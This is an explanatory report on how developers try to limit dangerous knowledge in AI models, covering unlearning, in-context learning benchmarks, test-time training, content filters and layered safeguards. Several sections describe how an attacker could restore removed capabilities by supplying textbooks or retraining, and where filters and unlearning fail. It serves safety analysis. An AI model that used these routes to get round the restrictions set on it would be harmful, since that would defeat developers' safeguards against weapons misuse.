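Wide gaps in a model's knowledge also cause problems for its developer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into removable "experts", which are parts of a network that handle only some of the tokens. Deleting these experts also removed knowledge of adjacent subjects. A milder clean-up spared those subjects but only suppressed the model's answers on the target test. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some dangerous capabilities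 are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A developer of a model for medical research can hardly remove all knowledge of biology to restrict one small part of it.

If the developer withheld textbook-level knowledge from training, an attacker would have to supply much more text. An abstract takes a few hundred tokens, but two 1,000-page textbooks would fill most of a million-token context window, and the model would have to understand the first well enough to follow the second.

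## Where learning from context falls short

A model may not be able to use two textbooks properly even if they fit in its context window. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly using a grammar of 57 rules, but got only about half its sentences right with a grammar of 8,037. Even a model that uses its material well can't learn what the material leaves out, and it keeps nothing after the session unless someone saves it. A developer who hopes that such weaknesses will preserve a capability limit needs to know which are permanent, which can be overcome with money or time, and which are disappearing.

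### Following every rule in an unfamiliar document

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in February, tests how well models apply knowledge from their context that is new to them. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the material (such as a legal system for a fictional country), altered real definitions and historical events, and used obscure or very recent documents. Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

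In one task, the context describes the commands for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind, and demands a nonexistent command for overriding the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro identified the command as nonexistent and refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request and didn't fill in which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four grading criteria, so it failed.

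There are 31,607 such criteria, an average of 16.6 per task. A language model judges whether an answer meets each one, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets them all. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of the ten models tested, and the average was 17.2%. The average input was only 10,400 tokens long, about 1% of a million-token window, so a lack of space in the context window wasn't the problem.

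The all-or-nothing rule makes a big difference to these figures. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 again and found that it met 76.0% of the criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had met each criterion independently with probability 0.76, it would have solved a typical task about 1% of the time:

0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01.

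It did much better than that because its mistakes cluster in certain tasks, and because some tasks have few criteria. It missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, and counting those as passes would raise its score to about 37%. Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, which seems generous, because those 281 tasks are only about a fifth of the failures. The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly rejected 1% of correct points would fail about 15% of perfect answers on tasks with 16.6 criteria.

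Most of the single misses, 75%, involved local rules for a valid answer, such as a required order, format or label, rather than facts. For instance, a context might require the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" in a log whenever an event number is missing, and a model might spot the missing number but omit the flag. GPT-5.1 usually understood these rules but didn't reliably apply them while answering the question. When the researchers had it list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94% of the corresponding criteria.

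Whether that would hold back someone misusing a model depends on the rule. An attacker doesn't care about the label in a log, but the same sort of mistake in a chemical procedure, such as skipping a purification step, could ruin the product. An expert can catch the mistake, but novices, who need the model most, are the least likely to notice it.

Models did best when the context resembled a reference manual. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, but on average they solved only 11.8% of the tasks that required finding a pattern in data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

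Si, Zhao and others tried in April 2026 to improve the results by having models write notes on each context. Their system, which Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, call Ctx2Skill, works without human help:

1. A model in the role of challenger invents questions about the context, with criteria for grading the answers.
2. Another copy, the reasoner, answers them with the help of its notes so far.
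3. A judge grades the answers.
4. Further copies study the failures and add whatever was missing to the reasoner's notes. They also study the successes and write notes that help the challenger ask harder questions.

After several rounds, the questions tend to become so peculiar that the notes get worse. The system therefore goes back over the notes from every round and tests them on a few hard and a few easy questions collected along the way. It keeps the notes with the highest value of

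[(hard solved + 1) / (hard total + 1)] × [(easy solved + 1) / (easy total + 1)].

Suppose there are five hard questions and five easy ones. With its early notes, the system solves two hard and five easy questions, for a score of 3/6 × 6/6 = 0.50. With its later notes, it solves three hard and two easy ones, for a score of 4/6 × 3/6 = 0.33, so it keeps the early notes.

The notes raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. In SkillsBench, agents did worse with their own notes, probably because nothing filtered out the bad ones. Here the invented questions filter out some bad notes, but they would miss a misreading shared by the challenger, reasoner and judge.

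All this practice uses many tokens. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reports 2.4 to 3.1 million per task on CL-bench Life, a companion test that Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes as built from everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. Almost every task in that test has its own context, so the notes have to be made again each time. An attacker with many questions about one manual would need to make them only once.

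Zhong and colleagues got further with a simpler method. The model lists the context's local rules, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and fixes any errors. GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of the tasks this way. None of twelve established methods for searching, reorganising or reviewing the context raised the score by even one point. However, the model was given sample lists from other tasks in the benchmark, so it may partly have learned what these graders tend to look for.

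| System | Reported in 2026 | CL-bench tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | February | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1 with self-written notes | April | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.1 with rule list, check and repair | July | 28.1 |
| Kimi K3 | September | 27.0 |
| Hy4-preview | September | 27.6 |

The September scores come from the AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026). In February, Kimi K3's predecessor scored 17.6% and an earlier Hy model scored 17.2%, so both makers gained about ten points in seven months. Tencent, which makes the Hy models, helped to create CL-bench, so it may have worked harder on this skill than others. None of these scores is for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2, which solves 96% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 60% for Kimi K3. The table therefore probably understates what is now possible.

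The AllSpark Team also trained a small model to learn from context. They took 3,515 public documents and changed the names and numbers so that a model couldn't answer from memory. A large model, Qwen3.8, then answered questions about each document, and the team kept only the questions it answered well with the document and badly without it. Training on about 10,000 such answers, followed by reinforcement learning, raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above that of Qwen3.8, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters. The small model's score on a test of factual knowledge hardly changed, so it had become better at using documents without gaining factual knowledge.

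AI systems seem to be getting more reliable at learning from context, though progress on CL-bench is slow and they still fail most of its tasks. People can already make the results somewhat more reliable by putting more resources into checking them.

### Games without instructions

A CL-bench context contains everything the model needs, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games launched in March 2026, the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells that changes only when the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and admitted a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it without training.

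The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level. With h = 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, a model that clears only the first, as efficiently as a person, gets 1/15 of the marks. A very low score can therefore hide a little learning.

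At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, although it had solved nearly every problem in four esoteric programming languages when it had a reference card, error messages and a clear goal.

The recordings show how models went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* recounts a game in which Opus 4.7 cleared the first level while believing, wrongly, that a click teleported its character. The level happened to be forgiving. The next one required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. (Small transformers had similar trouble with functions outside their training mix.)

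Eight months later, ARC Prize listed these scores:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated) | October | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100 |

Part of this rise came from letting models remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to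 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-6 Astra improved even more when the software preserved its reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 99.9% this way, compared with 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to write. With reasoning effort set to "none", the scores were 96.7% and 35.2%. Preserving its reasoning raised the score more than increasing its reasoning effort did.

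Astra wrote its notes in a kind of shorthand of its own. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists three operations on coloured mechanisms in the order it planned them. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

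The 99.9% run still cost far more per game than human testers did. It cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers received roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their numbering of colours although the prompt didn't mention it. The games are also small, closed worlds in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so they are much easier to learn from than a laboratory. Even so, the inability to learn without instructions looked close to absolute in May and was gone from the strongest models by September, though it persists in cheaper ones. Haiku 5.5 solves 89% of the original ARC puzzles and almost none of the games. A developer therefore can't infer this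 weakness from a model's other scores, or assume that its next model will share it.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People can do many things they can't fully explain, such as keeping a bicycle upright. This tacit knowledge doesn't appear in manuals, so a model can't learn it from them, however well it reads.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied several British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser first developed in Canada. They had experienced physicists and the published descriptions, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a move between laboratories. Talking to someone who understood the laser but had never made one work wasn't enough, and some people with the right contacts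 still failed.

Collins's later work suggests that much unspoken knowledge could be put into words. The laser's electrical leads had to be short, for example, and at first some builders didn't realise how much this mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, which Western groups failed to reproduce for about 20 years. They managed it after a member of the Russian team came to Glasgow. One of his tricks was to grease the thread that held the crystal by running it across his nose or behind his ear.

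Collins then published this trick, so a language model can now learn it from a sentence. People may leave a fact out because they want to keep an advantage, because a journal has no space for it or because they haven't noticed that it matters. In each case, asking the model to read more carefully won't help until someone writes the fact down, after which careful reading may be enough.

A written description of how to seal a glass tube in a flame doesn't give the reader the manual skill to do it, and a model has no body with which to practice. It can, however, explain the procedure to a person or control a robot. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on an early test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. The testers are already adding harder tasks.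 The scores are a poor guide to delicate laboratory work, but they make it hard to treat the lack of a body as a permanent barrier.

Slow experiments are a more stubborn obstacle. If getting a cell culture to grow takes 30 rounds of adjustment, each lasting three weeks and depending on the result of the last, the work takes 90 weeks even if the model thinks instantly. A better model might need only ten rounds by choosing better experiments, and a better-funded laboratory can run several cultures side by side, but neither makes the cells grow faster. For a developer, this is one of the more dependable sources of delay until someone publishes the result, which lets the next user skip the 90 weeks of work.

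### What a model can work out and check

No document contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture until October 2026, when OpenAI released one that an AI had produced. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns lists of constraints. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies the whole list, it is easy to find by guessing one value, working out the values that follow, and trying another guess if they conflict. The problem becomes difficult when the best choice satisfies almost every constraint but not all.

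Let ε and δ be any small positive numbers. The conjecture states that, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish a list of constraints where some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of them from one where no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. NP-hard means, roughly, that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known fast method. One consequence concerns dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

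Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So the system can't simply have found the essential idea in its training data or looked it up. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark.

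A model doesn't need a document when it can work out the missing information by reasoning. Mathematics is so favourable because a model can generate its own evidence. It can try an argument, find the flaw and try again, without waiting for cells to grow or asking a person whether the answer is right. Much of programming also works this way, and the low scores on EsoLang-Bench rose steeply once agents could run their code.

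A capability limit on a mathematical or computational subject is weaker than the texts available to the model would suggest. Deleting every account of an attack on a cipher won't help much if the model can rediscover the attack and test it on messages it has encrypted itself.

The proof doesn't show that a model could rebuild a whole field from nothing. The system that produced it had presumably read a great deal of complexity theory. A developer who filtered out that field would remove its definitions and techniques as well as the result, and the model would have to reinvent them first. That should make the work longer and more expensive, though nobody has measured by how much. A model also can't use proof to work out measured quantities or arbitrary names like Python's "def".

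### What remains when the session ends

Reloading a manual, or the model's notes on it, at the start of each session is usually cheap. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million for input still cached from an earlier request. At those rates, a 500,000-token manual costs $4 to read the first time and 20 cents each time after that, while the cache lasts. That is a trivial expense for an attacker, but a company that starts a million sessions with the same manual would pay at least $200,000.

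Experience from many jobs is harder to save, because someone or something has to decide what to keep. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests this on series of related tasks, in which a system can use what it learned earlier to do better later. Some of the systems keep the entire history in the context. Others keep a notepad, or use a memory program that extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next.

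Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both models from early 2026, took the top two places on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers 301 tasks in six series, using in-context learning alone. A more elaborate setup, Sonnet running inside Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came third and cost more. But a system can keep its whole history in context only while that history fits. With longer histories, it must choose what to discard, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a bad choice can hurt performance.

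### Turning context into changed weights

A system can also keep what it has learned by changing its weights during use. In test-time training, it does this for the problem in front of it. Suppose the context contains four solved examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and one unsolved case:

1. The system hides the answer to one solved example and treats it as a practice question, with the other three as its context. Doing this for each example in turn gives four practice questions.
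2. It makes many variants by rotating the grids, mirroring them or swapping colours.
3. It trains on these questions by gradient descent, so that the hidden answers become more probable.
4. It answers the unsolved case with the changed weights.
5. It then discards the changes, or saves them.

Changing all the weights for each puzzle would be wasteful, so systems often train a small addition instead. If W is a matrix of weights, they leave it alone and use

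W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A might have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively. W has 16.8 million weights, but the addition has only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Dherin and colleagues showed that a context acts on a model as if it had changed the weights slightly. Here the change actually happens, and someone can copy it to a disk.

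Akyürek and colleagues tried the method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training* (2024). On a set of difficult language tasks, a model with ten examples in its context scored 50.5%, and training on those examples raised its score to 57.8%. The method helped more with abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation calls test-time training the breakthrough of its 2024 competition, where the method reached 53.5% on the original ARC puzzles. The next year's winners combined it with artificially generated puzzles and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at 20 cents a puzzle.

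For a document, there are no solved examples to practise on, and training on the text itself works surprisingly badly. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues addressed this with SEAL, a system they described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model reads a passage and writes its own training material, mostly statements that follow from the passage. The system trains a copy of the model on that material, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. When the copy does well, the original model learns to write more material of that kind. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

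| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 |
| The passage and the model's first attempts at material | 39.7 |
| The passage and material from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| The passage and the model's material after practice | 47.0 |

The model learned to write slightly better training material for itself than a much larger model wrote for it, but it still missed more than half the questions about passages only a paragraph long. A second experiment tested a 1-billion-parameter model on a small set of easy ARC puzzles. It solved none from the examples in its context, 72.5% after learning to choose its own training exercises and settings, and all of them with a training recipe designed by people.

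SEAL also illustrates two standard problems with changing weights during use. The first is catastrophic forgetting. As the model took in one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, because the same weights hold old and new knowledge and training on the new overwrites some of the old. Text in a context window isn't overwritten this way, though a full window causes other problems. The second problem is the amount of computation required. Testing a single candidate set of training material took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than reading the passage, and the practice phase needed many such tests. It also needed questions with known answers.

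By the end of 2026, systems that adapt during use had become much better at puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the competition results of December 4. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and the winning score in a separate contest on the ARC-AGI-3 games was 72.56%. Anyone can download the winning systems and run them offline. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", a broad term that also covers methods with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from weight changes. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the games came from keeping its reasoning in the context.

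Solving puzzles is also very different from recovering a science that was filtered out of a model's training data. O'Brien's models resisted training on some 300 million tokens about the removed subject, so a few minutes of training on one manual is unlikely to restore a field. It might store the manual's contents, though less accurately than a saved copy would. For now, a user who wants a model to remember something does better to keep the text and supply it again each session, which costs a little money. If weight changes became cheaper and erased less of what the model had already learned, the effect would matter more to developers, because each session would leave behind a model that nobody had tested.

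## Restricting what a model can learn

After a developer removes a subject from a model's weights, the model can still learn it from a textbook, so a more lasting limit has to restrict that learning. Building a system that learns badly in the restricted domain targets the argument's first premise, that the system can learn the subject. Keeping the textbook out of the context targets the second, that the material is within reach. Clearing the system's memory after each session targets the third, because all the learning then has to fit into one session. Screening users targets the fourth, because fewer of them will then want to teach the model something dangerous.

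### Specialised systems

Developers could automate many tasks by building a separate system for each, instead of one system that can do, or learn to do, all of them. Carlsmith considers this option in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Each system would be less capable, so it should be easier to keep safe, and mistakes would matter less. Developers can also tune a specialised system more closely to its job. Carlsmith uses Ben Garfinkel's example of the iPhone, whose flashlight and camera are worse than the best ones sold separately.

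People carry the phone anyway because one device is handier than five, and Carlsmith lists several reasons why generality is useful in AI too. A factory with specialised robots may have to buy new ones whenever it changes its product. Separate systems can cost more to create and store. They are also harder to coordinate, for example when one assistant handles email, another scheduling and a third travel. If they coordinate well, together they may act like the general system the developer was trying to avoid.

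Carlsmith's last reason is that there are few examples to learn from for some tasks, such as designing a good railway network or running a company. A developer may therefore have to train a system broadly first and specialise it afterwards, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text of all kinds and then fine-tuned it for coding. He adds that the most efficient route to widespread automation may be a general agent that learns new tasks quickly.

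This last reason matters most for capability limits. A specialist made from a general model usually keeps the general model's ability to learn. If a delivery company instructs a general model to discuss only parcels, it restricts what the model may do but barely changes what it can learn. A counterexample to the first premise would have to be a model whose narrowness comes from training. The small transformers that learned straight lines and sine waves but failed on their sum suggest that narrow training can produce a narrow learner, although those models had no practical use.

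A narrow system isn't necessarily safe either. Carlsmith points out that a system highly skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, even if it lacked other skills.

### Drexler's proposal for distilled learners

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to produce specialists from a powerful general learner. He assumed that AI systems could already build better AI systems, and that nobody understood what was inside them. MDL stands for "minimum description length", a measure of how compactly something can be specified. The proposal works like this:

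1. The developer has a capable AI rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible, on condition that the result can still pass a broad range of tests after studying suitable material.
2. The developer teaches copies of this small learner, first how to learn and then one speciality each, and controls and records everything they receive. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering".
3. A further round of shrinking removes whatever the speciality doesn't need. This can include the ability to learn.
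4. Each task starts from the same saved state, so nothing carries over from the one before.
5. Specialists exchange only narrow kinds of data, such as equations or engineering specifications, and together they handle larger jobs.

The first step removes facts because they take up space and someone can teach them again later. A small learner doesn't need to contain a Chinese dictionary, and it couldn't guess its contents. Infants show that a system can be very good at learning languages without knowing any words at first. Drexler makes much the same point about most of biology, and about chemistry that depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron.

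He expects the remaining knowledge to fall within mathematics, logic, computer science and similar fields. Metering would do little in these fields because a capable system can work out much for itself.

Drexler also writes that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. He adds that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people can combine safe components into a risky system.

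Developers of language models already do some of this. Data filtering is a crude form of metering, and a model with fixed weights starts every session from the same state. The first step, separating learning from knowledge, is harder to apply to language models. Drexler argues that machine learning already makes this separation, since a learning system can have a compact specification and contain no facts until someone trains it. That is true of the training algorithm, but a language model's ability to learn in context comes from training on varied data. It is therefore unclear how much of that data developers could leave out and still have a model that learns well from a manual.

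Removing the ability to learn suits language models even less. A specialist model without that ability can't read the contract a user attaches, follow her firm's house style or use a tool released last week, and such tasks are much of what people want from a language model. The loss would hardly matter for a system that only reads postcodes or checks circuit layouts.

### Blocking learning in one domain

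A less drastic option is to build a model that learns from its context as usual, except in one subject. Shumailov and colleagues ask for something similar, a way to limit a model's reasoning that holds no matter what the prompt contains.

Circuit breaking is the closest existing method to restricting what a model can learn. As a model processes text, it computes vectors called activations. Circuit breaking trains the model on harmful texts until its activations are at right angles to those the texts originally produced, so later layers no longer receive the signal they relied on. That is why the models O'Brien and colleagues trained this way often failed biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer.

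The treatment only slightly lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading. But none of those tests involved reading harmless biology texts, where one would expect the damage.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* measured damage of this kind with harmless facts about invented authors. After unlearning these facts, two small models answered questions about the authors with the relevant facts in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the 2-billion-parameter model worse at this, by 15.5% to 100%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the six caused losses of 13.4% to 100%.

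RMU offered the best balance between forgetting the authors and keeping other abilities, but models treated with it scored below 0.05 out of 1 when the prompt contained the facts. One prompt asked how an author brought his native Kuwait into his writing and included the answer. The model treated with RMU wrote "den" repeatedly. A model treated with another method answered only "patrie", French for homeland.

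Most of the methods penalise a model for producing the content it is meant to forget, and the penalty seems to carry over to cases where the model is only reading that content. One method, UNDIAL, instead trains the model towards different answers. It did less damage to the models' ability to read the content but was less effective at making them forget it.

The paper's remedy makes the trade-off explicit. Training minimises

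−λ_f × (error on the forgotten facts) + λ_r × (error on other facts) + λ_c × (departure from the original model's answers when the text is supplied),

where each λ sets how much its term counts. The last term is the paper's addition, and it raised the average reading score from 0.54 to 0.98 on the smaller model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the larger.

So a developer can largely choose whether a model that has forgotten something can still use text about it. To block this, the developer could in principle reverse the sign of the last term, which would penalise the model for using the text. But the model would still have to recognise the forbidden subject in unfamiliar wording, and a doctor with a good reason to ask about it would also get "den".

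More selective unlearning methods disrupt a model's other abilities less. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that unlearning fails because it targets patterns a model uses for many purposes. Their method finds the directions in the model's internal state that many texts share and excludes them from its updates, so that unlearning affects only what is specific to a given fact. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts, it reduced accuracy after an attack over 30 times as much as circuit breaking did, while disrupting general performance 30 times less.

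That precision is useful for removing facts. It probably works against a developer who wants to block new learning, because the model keeps the related biology it would need to understand a paper someone gives it.

### Filtering the material

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need content filtering even if unlearning is perfect. A filter can check what a user types or pastes, what a search tool retrieves, and what the model writes.

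Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such system. Classifiers check for requests to do restricted biology tasks and for harmful output. When one fires, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. To build the classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules separating allowed from restricted content, prepared training data based on those rules, and checked that the trained classifiers still fired on harmful material.

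O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dual-use knowledge out of the training data, put it in a database, and let the model consult the database only when it is working for trusted users. The model would learn from the retrieved documents in context, so the developer could use the same weights for everyone. The developer would still need to filter what untrusted users paste in, since some of them may have their own copy of the material.

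Filters have trouble with text that is equally useful for good and bad purposes. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Shumailov and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that filtering has fundamental limits, partly because the harm in a request can depend on its context.

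Harmless pieces of information can also add up to restricted knowledge. If tigers are the forbidden subject, a document about big cats and one about striped coats should both pass the filter, but a model that has read both may be able to reason about tigers. Reviewing the combinations in advance is impractical, since even 1,000 harmless statements make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

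What a model can infer from a set of statements also depends on what it already knows and how well it reasons, so a filter strict enough for one model may be too lax for its successor. Checking the output helps because the filter then examines the conclusion instead of the statements behind it, though it still has to recognise the conclusion. It is also unclear who is responsible when a model infers a dangerous fact from a harmless one supplied by a user. Shumailov and colleagues take this as another reason not to rely on unlearning alone.

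### Whether layers add up

Defenders of these measures don't claim that any one of them is perfect. Safety engineers often compare a series of barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if half the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, 5% do.

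Layers of protection help most when their weaknesses differ, as those of data filtering and circuit breaking did in O'Brien's 2025 experiments. Models with both layers resisted prompts containing solved questions, and attacks on their internal states, better than models with filtering alone. Retraining combined with supplied text still defeated models with both layers, but a developer can largely prevent retraining by keeping the weights private. The same layers should therefore protect a model better when it runs on a company's own servers than when anyone can download it.

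*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that developers may rely too heavily on unlearning, including the paper's own method, which was tested only against retraining. It recommends adding independent audits, access controls and monitoring.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the layers of protection Anthropic uses against known chemical and biological weapons: classifiers, access controls for users exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report flaws, plans for a rapid response, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic judges the remaining risk of catastrophe to be "low, but still not negligible".

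That is a judgement by the company selling the model. The most useful figure would be how often a determined attacker gets through every layer. Existing measurements give only indirect evidence of this, because they test single layers and pairs of layers against attacks that researchers thought to try.

### What the system keeps

Clearing the context after each session hardly hinders an attacker, who can easily paste the same manual in again. It is more effective against unplanned learning. Without this clearing, an agent that has worked in a laboratory for a year might have picked up techniques that no one has tested it for.

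Drexler also gives an ordinary engineering reason for restarting from a saved state, which is that consistent behaviour makes faults easier to find. He describes a looser version for a system that designs machines. The components that create designs don't change from one job to the next, but a "curator" keeps a catalogue of new designs that work well, which those components can consult. The system improves with experience, and its memory consists of designs that an engineer can open and inspect. The skill files that agents now load are somewhat like this, except that they can hold instructions on any subject.

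Fixed weights also let a developer test the same model that people will use. To find out what the model could learn, testers have to give it the kind of material an attacker would have. A simple test would give the model new problems on their own, with a relevant textbook, and with an irrelevant text of the same length. If only the textbook improves the model's results, the model is using what the textbook teaches.

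Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5.1 partly do this. The biology and chemistry testers generally had web search, research tools and an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. Experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The scale therefore measures what the model adds to material a person could find anyway. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third chemist gave it 0.

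In another exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

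Results like these make it hard for a developer to argue that the model is safe because it lacks knowledge, and Anthropic doesn't make that argument. It already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. On a virology test that includes images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. However, Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace the few specialists who could develop new weapons, because it seldom has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, is too optimistic about its plans, and makes mistakes that take expertise to catch.

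Giving the model another textbook wouldn't obviously fix these faults, so the conclusion is less vulnerable to in-context learning than a claim that the model lacks knowledge would be. It may not hold for the next model, as the sudden rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests. Anthropic also says the faults may be more pronounced in the version without refusals than in the released model, so the tests may have understated what the released weights can do. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more of them with human participants, and commission independent assessments of the risk.

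### What each restriction costs

A general assistant would lose the most if its ability to learn were removed. It would miss most of the gains that agents got from instruction files on SkillsBench, and its owner would need another system for each new kind of work.

Blocking a model from one domain has little effect on its other work but can make it nearly useless within that domain, as the RMU results show. The block therefore hurts people who need the model for legitimate work there, such as doctors and vaccine researchers if the domain is virology.

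Filters also burden these people, and Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average when the model came out in June. That sounds small, but misuse is presumably very rare. If one session in 100,000 were an attempt at it, a safeguard that fired in 5% of sessions would interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions for each harmful one. (The interruption is fairly mild, since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.)

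At first Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. In August it released a more precise classifier, which reduced this blocking by about 85% in its tests. Most questions about symptoms or lab results then got through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

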